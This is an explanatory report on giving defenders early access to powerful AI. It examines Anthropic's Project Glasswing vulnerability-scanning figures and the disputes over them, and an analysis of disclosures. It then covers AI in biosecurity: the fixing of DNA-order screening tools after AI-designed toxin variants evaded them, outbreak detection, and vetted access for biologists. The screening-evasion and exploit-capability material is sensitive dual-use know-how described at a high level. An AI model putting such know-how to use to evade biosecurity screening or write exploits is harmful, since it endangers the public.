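In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. The finalists in DARPA's contest, by contrast, had released their tools to everyone. Project Glasswing is a practical trial of differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. So far it has uncovered flaws much faster than people have repaired them.

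### From 50 organisations to three tiers

The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the 7 April announcement, as Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study from Queen Mary University of London.

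Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, explains why the company gave defenders early access. According to the update, no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model, and other companies would soon have similar models. Anthropic reasoned that fixing the most widely used software before these models spread would leave attackers less to exploit.

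On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

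A week later, Anthropic announced a public model of the same class, Fable 5, which passed some high-risk cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The US government soon used export controls to order the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cyber Security News dates the suspension to 12 June and reports that Anthropic later prepared to redeploy Mythos 5.

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed some safeguards on its public models for security professionals. In August, Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more defenders. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. StateScoop reports a separate $15 million programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the US. In October, Anthropic divided the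 verification programme into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
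| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, and Anthropic and the US government together review new applicants for that tier. Anthropic normally keeps data on how members use the models so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

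Anthropic chose the original partners because their software was important, while the tiers depend more on what applicants need to do. The company expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the strongest tools, far too many to investigate in depth. A two-day check can admit many more defenders, but it gives less protection against a convincing impostor.

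Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A hospital's security team in a country that Anthropic does not serve cannot get access, even if its purpose is harmless.

### Why 23,019 candidates became 75 patches

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, and maintainers had patched 75 serious ones. Nobody had yet checked most of the other candidates, so the small number of patches does not show that they were invalid.

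The 23,019 candidates were of every severity, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, which meant reproducing each problem and reassessing its severity. The drop from 23,019 to 1,752 therefore reflects a shortage of reviewers and does not measure the model's accuracy.

Mythos Preview usually identified real flaws but often overrated their severity. Of the 1,752 candidates checked, 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection will be too high if the reviewers began with the most promising candidates.

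Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and another 827 confirmed ones were waiting to be reported. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Normally, its staff or the security firms looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed description before reporting a flaw. About 175 of the 530 seem to have been reported without these checks, because some projects asked for unreviewed reports, and for those Anthropic relied on the model's own severity rating.

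Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%. Anthropic offers three explanations. Most of the reports were still well inside the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count may be too low. Many maintainers were also already overloaded. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched, which would make repair look faster than it is.

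Flaws seem to get fixed faster when the organisation that finds them also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a product that ran on the weaker Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

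### The figures in November

Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source findings on a public dashboard, last updated on 2 November. The dashboard counts flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so its totals for May are higher than those for serious flaws alone.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
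| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), the reports covered 281 projects in May and 680 by November. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic reported flaws faster than maintainers fixed them, so the number without a known patch also rose, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers had responded to 91% of reports in May and 71% in November, which suggests they were finding it harder to keep up.

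Anthropic calls human review the step that limits its progress. The table suggests that reporting is also causing delays, because the security firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had reported, up from about 1,300 in May. Some of these will be duplicates or flaws maintainers already knew about, but others are real flaws that Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report. More reviewers would not help much if confirmed flaws then waited to be reported.

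### VulnCheck's 217 and Anthropic's 629

On 9 November the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher account, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by its researcher Patrick Garrity. It compares 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed and calls the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by publication.

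VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers use, so it benefits if customers conclude that the number of vulnerabilities AI finds is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic sells the models that find them, so it has the opposite interest.

The 217 fixes come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding the company has reported or plans to report. An entry at first shows little more than a coded fingerprint, and Anthropic reveals the details only when the disclosure period ends. The dashboard's count of 629 covers any reported flaw for which "a patch has landed after the report was sent" (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), including flaws whose details are still secret.

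This delay probably explains part of the gap, but not all. In early September, VulnCheck found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Anthropic normally publishes details about 45 days after a patch, so nearly all of those 421 should have been in the ledger by 2 November, but it listed only 217. Anthropic may have been slow to update some entries, or may have marked them as withdrawn or duplicate. The cause is unclear from its public explanations.

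VulnCheck's own research suggests that the figure of 217 repairs is too low. The company found 442 entries attributable to Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and software makers usually publish these entries together with a fix. Some of the 442 may come from work outside Glasswing, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Using 37,966 as the base also makes the repair rate look worse than it is. A maintainer cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported, so the 5,087 reported flaws are a fairer base. The dashboard's repair rate on that base is 12%, compared with VulnCheck's 0.6%.

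A fix rate of 12% is still low, and the programme's recent start no longer explains it well. The 90-day period for every flaw reported by 22 May had ended by late August. Even if all 421 patches recorded in early September were for those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only 26% of them. Some of the rest were false alarms or flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, but VulnCheck is right that fixes have fallen far behind discoveries.

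VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. It takes the rise in ledger entries marked as duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings. It lists flaws that somebody else had already reported as "withdrawn", a category of 419 entries that also includes other kinds of correction. The duplicates do show that there are fewer separate flaws than candidates. More than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates, and nobody has checked most of the other candidates.

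VulnCheck also questions how the share of reviewed findings confirmed as real could rise to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the flaw exists, even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The 94.2% is therefore the share of Claude's reviewed findings that are real flaws, and it overstates the share that are new and worth a maintainer's time.

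Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws. By Mosk's figures, they use about 1% of published vulnerabilities within the first few months, so four or five would be typical, and a difference that small could easily be chance. VulnCheck presents the low number as evidence against the alarm around Mythos, but the number would also be low if maintainers were fixing flaws before attackers found them, as Anthropic hopes.

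Neither count includes the flaws that partners found in their own products. After a month, partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. The two counts also don't show how many users have installed the patches.

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had objected in June to how much of this the public must take on trust. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and thought there was "something fishy" about figures that showed so many flaws and so few patches. The ledger partly addresses his complaint, because anyone can check that the details Anthropic publishes match the fingerprint it posted earlier, so the company cannot rewrite a finding unnoticed. The ledger does not help with the partners' 10,000 flaws, for which Anthropic has published only totals and a few examples. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw has no patch, but it also prevents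 outsiders from checking the programme's most impressive number.

### What curl's maintainers received

In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on the code of the download tool curl. After the maintainers weeded out some false alarms, one low-impact vulnerability remained, according to anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026).

Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that other AI tools had already scanned the code. Over the previous eight to ten months, those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview may have found little because few bugs remained. A project that nobody had scanned would better test what the model can find.

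Schneier went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Curl's experience gives him some support, since weaker tools had found far more vulnerabilities there than Mythos did, and Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, because it found over ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Neither case was a controlled comparison. The evidence that Mythos leads is stronger for exploitation, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench and its nearest public rival, GPT-5.5, scored 40.7.

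In October, Anthropic changed how it reports vulnerabilities because it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. The service, OSS Scanner, sends maintainers reports that no person has checked, as Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. Projects have to sign up, which is fairer than sending volunteers many reports they didn't ask for, but the work of checking moves from paid security firms to the maintainers.

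Curl joined and received the first message on 5 November, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The service sent 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck and Poireault describe, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. If each of the 45 took an hour to assess, the maintainers would spend more than a working week on them and might confirm only a few minor flaws.

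That is far below the 94.2% of findings that security firms confirmed. The firms only had to decide whether a flaw was real, whereas a maintainer also asks whether it endangers anyone who uses the software as intended. Many of curl's easier flaws were also gone by then. The result therefore cannot be applied to every project, but it suggests that a model may produce the fewest useful findings per report in the best-maintained software.

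Better models have changed the problem for maintainers but haven't solved it. Curl used to receive many worthless AI-written reports. By May almost all the reports were legitimate, but they arrived at the same pace. Legitimate reports take more work than worthless ones, which can be discarded, because each needs a fix, a test and perhaps a public notice. Attaching an AI-written patch would save some of that work, but, as in DARPA's contest, somebody would still have to check it.

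### Disclosures at firms with and without access

Mosk's November 2026 study covers the partners' own products, which VulnCheck and the dashboard leave out. He used public vulnerability disclosures to compare 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The comparison runs from six months before the launch to six months after. Subtracting the change at the Chinese firms from the change at the Glasswing firms removes the effect of anything that influences disclosures equally in both groups.

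By this measure, access to the model was associated with an increase of about 120% in disclosures, or 36 more per firm each month. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 230%. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, so the increase was not limited to trivial bugs.

Mosk also checked whether repairs slowed down. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reports each flaw and when a fix appears. Firms with access took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This is encouraging, but it covers only flaws that the firms have fixed and disclosed. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, so there may be a backlog of flaws that have not been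 made public.

The programme may also have helped firms outside it. Mosk estimates that an outside researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. These researchers may have moved to other code because the model was finding the flaws in Glasswing code first. But their reports on Glasswing code were already falling before the launch, so the model may not explain the whole drop.

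### Whether the Chinese firms are a fair control

The comparison works only if disclosures in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no sign that the groups were diverging before the partners got early access in March. He also repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect.

Chinese law could distort the comparison. Firms there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. But published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month. Tighter rules should also have made firms' own disclosures rarer, yet the share of flaws published by organisations outside the firms' control barely changed,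 from 63% before the launch to 61% after.

The Glasswing firms disclosed many more vulnerabilities than the Chinese firms they are compared with. They averaged 29 a month before the launch, while even the 27 largest or best-known Chinese firms averaged five. About two thirds of all the Chinese disclosures came from five firms, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Many of the smaller firms disclosed nothing all year, so their counts stay at zero throughout the comparison. Using only the 27 named firms lowers the estimated increase to about 90%. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, leaves the estimate unchanged, but the nine Russian firms added only ten vulnerabilities, too few to test it properly.

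Large firms outside China and Russia are a closer match, and compared with 26 of them, the increase was only about 40%. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. The shorter period probably explains much of the difference between 40% and 120%, since the increase over the Chinese firms was also much smaller in April and May than later in the summer.

The hardest problem is that Chinese firms could not use any Anthropic or OpenAI models, so the study may be measuring the benefit of American AI in general. Mosk tested this by allowing for a separate jump in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The increase he attributes to Mythos Preview then falls to about 63%, with another 57% dating from February. This may underestimate Mythos Preview's effect, since the February jump also includes any increase in March, when partners already had early access.

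The same doubt arises from the records of who found the flaws. Credited finds by the firms' own teams rose eightfold, from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which fits the idea that the model helped them. But reports from outsiders, who did not have Mythos Preview, tripled from 18 to 54, a larger increase in absolute terms. The outsiders may have been using better public models, or the publicity around Glasswing may have attracted them.

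The Chinese firms are therefore a reasonable control for testing whether disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose unusually fast, but a weak one for testing whether Mythos Preview caused the whole increase. A rise of 40% to 60% due to the model would fit the evidence better than a doubling, though the exact figure can't be determined from these data.

### A smaller share exploited, but not fewer attacks

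Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so more disclosure could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when no attacks are prevented, which Mosk calls dilution. Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firms then get a better tool and disclose 3,000 flaws, but attackers still exploit 14. The share is now 0.47%, two thirds lower, but users have suffered just as many attacks.

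The way firms find flaws makes dilution more likely. Some vulnerabilities become public only because a victim or security company notices an attack that uses them, so they count as exploited from the first day. A flaw that a model finds by reading code has usually not been exploited, so adding thousands of these lowers the share of vulnerabilities that have been exploited almost automatically.

To see whether attacks themselves became rarer, Mosk counted exploited flaws and compared the Glasswing firms with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. He found no significant change. For flaws exploited within three months of publication, his best estimate is a fall of about a third, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. Such attacks are too rare for two months of disclosures to show clearly whether they declined.

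Even the fall in the share is uncertain. Compared with the Chinese firms, it was statistically significant for exploitation within one month but not within three. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, it was significant within three months but not within one. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes a median of 175 days after publication to appear, so a one-month window misses most of them. Mosk describes the decline as "suggestive rather than established", but in his abstract he concludes more confidently that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them.

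The data suggest that publishing many more flaws did not set off a large wave of early attacks. That could change, because the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds.

The clearest sign that the programme is depriving attackers of flaws they would have used would be a fall in zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public. The Glasswing firms had only about four such flaws a month, and attackers had probably developed most of the exploits used by September before the launch, so a real fall might not show up until well into 2027. By then attackers may have similar models, which would make the programme's effect harder to isolate.

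## Using AI to defend against biological threats

In a biological counterpart to Project Glasswing, a team led by Microsoft spent ten months working privately with companies to fix the tools that check DNA orders. Few other biological defences can improve that quickly. AI can speed up work done at a computer, but a new vaccine still has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people.

### How companies check DNA orders

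Scientists can order a gene from a company that makes DNA and receive it within days. Many of these companies first screen the order with software that compares it with sequences from known toxins and dangerous pathogens. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that government lists of dangerous agents are not organised by sequence, so the companies need their own list. Their trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, maintains one, and in 2025 it set up a separate body to agree on which sequences every screening tool should catch.

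*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene. An order identifies the customer as well as the sequence, so a company can check both before it ships anything and can report suspicious customers to the police.

The software works well on ordinary sequences. The US standards agency, NIST, sent a test set to several developers without telling them the answers. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences.

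False alarms are common, partly because dangerous organisms also have many harmless genes. *Beyond sequence similarity* lists these unnecessary flags among the method's weaknesses. Even a very accurate tool will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous orders are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, ten of them dangerous, and its software catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,000 harmless orders and nine or ten dangerous ones. Staff then have to work out which customers have a good reason for their order.

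### The repair of the screening tools

In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening*, published in *Science*, that AI-designed variants of harmful proteins could escape some screening tools. By then they had known about the problem for two years.

The problem first came up in a case study for a workshop in October 2023. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read the paper there and advised the researchers not to distribute it. They then disclosed the problem privately, as they would a software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team worked with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published only once the updates were in wide use.

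Updates to screening software are easier to distribute than most software patches because few organisations have to install them. When a DNA company updates its screening tool, the update covers every order it receives, and its customers don't have to do anything.

Before the updates, one tool flagged only about 23% of the AI-designed variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Afterwards, average detection rose to 72%. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that only about 3% of variants were missed. The figures probably differ because many of the variants would be unlikely to work as toxins, and the 3% appears to refer only to those that computer models judged more likely to work. If so, 3% is the better measure of the remaining danger, but it depends on those models being right, because nobody made the proteins.

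*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites later laboratory work with harmless proteins as evidence that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated software.

The same paper, published in July 2026, reports a harder test of the updated tools. Two of the four performed well without further changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers conclude that the updated tools are effective against widely used AI design methods.

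That conclusion is reasonable, but the test left out the hardest cases. It used only variants that at least three of the four tools had caught in the earlier study, so it gives little information about those that had escaped. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, but they are frank about the method's limits and expect it to become less effective as design tools improve.

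All four tools mainly look for similarity to known threats. If AI could design harmful proteins that barely resemble natural ones, the tools would miss them. Software that predicts what a protein does might catch them, but Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use. They think current AI models are largely unable to design such proteins, which gives defenders some time, though nobody knows how much.

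Another approach is to put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without damaging their function. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes an early method for doing this, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. A DNA company that found the mark would know the protein came from an AI tool and could look at it more carefully. The absence of a mark would prove little, because many design tools are open for anyone to alter and might not add one.

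### Who can see the sensitive data

Publishing everything would have helped other scientists check the *Science* study, but it could also have helped people evade screening. The experts Microsoft consulted disagreed about how much to release. The team divided its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

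Researchers who want the material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits what they can share. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to keep the system running. The 2026 study uses the same arrangement.

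This is stricter than the usual practice for software flaws, whose details generally become public soon after a patch. The difference makes sense because a software patch removes the flaw from any machine that installs it, while updated screening tools still miss some variants and some DNA companies may not screen at all. The drawback is that outsiders need permission to check the detection figures in detail.

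### Companies that do not screen

In most places, screening has been voluntary. The industry consortium wrote its first standards in 2009, and the US government followed with guidance in 2010. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a move towards legal requirements in the US, with similar efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. DNA companies support such rules, probably in part because those that screen bear a cost their competitors can avoid.

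The newest US DNA screening policy covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Congress would have to act to extend it to private buyers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Up to one company in five might still not screen properly, and an attacker needs only one, so Sentinel Bio also wants nobody to be able to tell from public information which companies would let a dangerous order through.

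AI could make it cheap enough for more DNA synthesis companies to check their customers. Staff have to confirm where a customer works, look for relevant publications and search sanctions lists, which costs about ten times as much per order as checking the sequence. In *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), Acelas and colleagues gave these tasks to five AI models and to human screeners, using 41 customer profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for people. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including the time a person spent reviewing the AI's report.

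The lead in accuracy is uncertain because there were only 41 profiles and the best of five models was singled out afterwards. The cost saving is too large to doubt. The bill for the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example would fall from about $14,000 to under $1,200.

The models missed more warning signs in the email addresses of Chinese customers than in those of other customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal addresses. Acelas and colleagues want a person to make the final decision on every order. But neither a person nor a model can easily spot a real scientist who has a genuine employer and hides their purpose. Anthropic faced the same problem with the five research projects it investigated.

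### Detecting an outbreak sooner

If screening fails, or somebody obtains a pathogen another way, noticing the outbreak early can still limit the damage. AI can search hospital records for unusual clusters of illness and pick out unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage. It can also help design proteins that capture a virus from a sample, which *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* suggests would make the virus easier to detect. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that defensive uses like these deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

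But somebody still has to collect the samples and take them to a laboratory, and officials have to confirm the result and act on it. Suppose a city tests its sewage once a week, and analysts need three days to recognise a new virus in the data. If AI did the analysis in an hour, the warning would come about three days sooner. In an outbreak where cases double every three days, the city would start its response with half as many cases. Collecting samples every day instead of every week would also save three days on average, without AI.

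Earlier warnings also help only if the authorities believe them. If a system often raises false alarms, officials may learn to wait for confirmation and lose the time that AI had saved. Bengio and colleagues point to another obstacle outside the software, the need for organisations to share their data.

### Designing vaccines and treatments

AI can shorten the search for a promising drug or vaccine. Researchers have designed proteins that bind to influenza virus and to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, which could lead to treatments. Many AI designs fail in the laboratory, but a team that can generate candidates quickly can test more of them.

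The later steps are harder to speed up. Researchers must give the product to volunteers and wait to see whether it is safe and whether it works. Regulators then review the results, factories make the doses, and health workers deliver them. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the US did not authorise the vaccine until December, so even instant design would have saved only days.

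AI could help more with diseases for which nobody knows how to make a good vaccine, because the search itself can take years. It may also prevent wasted trials by identifying weak candidates earlier. The largest gain may come from starting before an outbreak. If researchers use AI to design treatments for whole families of viruses and complete the early trials beforehand, some of the slow steps will be done when a new virus appears. Governments or charities would have to pay for that work, since no company can count on selling a treatment for an outbreak that may never happen.

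The same tools can also help an attacker. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts how easily an emerging virus will spread, which could guide vaccine development or help someone make the virus worse.

### Whether biology favours attackers

Offence currently has the advantage in biology and AI may increase it, according to Bengio and colleagues' account of *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 RAND study by Aveggio, Patel and colleagues. The study identifies five differences between attackers and defenders, which *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises.

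| Difference | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers | A pathogen spreads by itself, while people must develop, test, make and deliver a vaccine |
| Cost | Attackers | Making a pathogen costs far less than protecting a population |
| Range of threats | Attackers | An attacker chooses one pathogen, while defenders face more than 1,500 known ones and any new variants |
| Room for failure | Attackers | An attacker can try again, while one missed attack could be a catastrophe |
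| Tools and knowledge | Defenders | Governments, companies and scientists have more money and can work openly |

The count of four against one doesn't show how much each difference matters. Speed is the most important of the four for a contagious disease. It matters much less for a toxin or a non-contagious disease, because the number of victims does not keep growing by itself.

The comparison of costs is less convincing. Vaccine factories and disease monitoring are expensive, but they also protect people against natural outbreaks, so only part of their cost should count as defence against attack. Governments can also spend far more than a terrorist group. The range of threats also looks smaller without the pathogens that spread poorly, since few of the 1,500 could cause a pandemic.

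An attacker who keeps trying after failing may injure themselves, run out of money or attract the police. Defenders can also survive some failures. If screening misses an order, early detection may still contain the outbreak, and if detection comes too late, treatments can reduce the number of deaths.

The study is weaker support for the claim about AI, which was not its main subject. It argues that cheaper tools, including AI, could erode the one advantage defenders have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) addresses AI more directly and argues that cures would lag behind new threats. But attackers also face slow physical work, as the laboratory trials with novices showed, so faster design alone does not guarantee a faster attack.

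Some people think technology could shift the advantage from attackers to defenders. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who accepts that attackers have an advantage in biology but finds it "conceivable" that future technology will shift the balance towards defence. It also cites Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who calls for "defensive acceleration", or developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology.

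The best argument for their view is that some protections work against any pathogen, or at least a broad class of them. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of airborne diseases, including those nobody has identified. Broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses, could be ready before an attack. Such measures would reduce two of the attackers' advantages, because defenders would not need to guess the pathogen or wait for a vaccine against it.

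Even partial protection can greatly slow an outbreak. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air and other measures cut transmission by 40%, each person infects 1.2 others, and the tenth round has about six new cases. A cut of more than half would make the outbreak shrink. Real measures would not work equally well everywhere, and cleaning the air in offices and schools does little to prevent infections at home.

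AI contributes little to this part of the defence. It could help discover a broad-spectrum antiviral, but improving the air in millions of buildings mostly takes money, equipment and installers. Until such protections are in place, IFP expects the response to an attack to look much like the response to COVID-19, with lockdowns and a wait for vaccines. On present evidence, attackers have the advantage once a new contagious disease is spreading. Their advantage is much smaller before then, because they still have to succeed in a laboratory and may have to get past a DNA company's screening.

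### Access for vetted biologists

Developers' safeguards on their models can also hinder defensive research, so companies have begun to loosen them for approved scientists. OpenAI has two main routes for access. Organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, where they provide information about themselves and their planned uses. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, is for specialised research and has a separate approval process.

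In May 2026, OpenAI added a programme specifically for defence, which also gave US federal agencies early access to GPT-Rosalind (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). The company pays for approved developers to use the model. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists outbreak monitoring, epidemic modelling, vaccines, treatments and non-drug measures among the eligible work.

Like Glasswing, the programme is a form of differential access, but it has no public results comparable to Glasswing's counts of repaired flaws. Its progress will also be harder to measure than Glasswing's, because the value of a better epidemic model may not be clear until there is an epidemic.

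Vetting favours scientists at established institutions. A student or a small laboratory in a poor country may have an equally good reason to use the model but find it harder to prove. Blocked questions and slow approvals also hinder people who study dangerous diseases the most. Screening of DNA orders has the same effect, since a vaccine laboratory may need exactly the sequences that the software flags.

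These programmes also do not cover the many specialised AI tools that biologists download and run themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Restricting them would hamper research, since much of biology depends on sharing tools and data freely. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a researcher named Guerra suggests keeping most data open and letting only legitimate scientists use the datasets most prone to misuse. That would spare most biologists the paperwork, but it would not restrict dangerous tools and data that people have already downloaded.

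## When the case for dual-use defence holds and when it fails

The argument that AI's dangerous abilities can also protect people looks stronger for software than for biology, because software repairs can spread so quickly. Even for software, it rests on five premises:

1. The skill that finds flaws also helps to repair them.
2. Defenders get that skill no later than attackers.
3. Users install patches before attackers act.
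4. Defenders remove flaws faster than new ones appear.
5. The most exposed organisations take part.

A premise of the case for dual-use defence can hold for one organisation but not another. Mozilla could use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in Firefox, repair them itself and send out an update. The same model does little for a school with an old server that nobody maintains.

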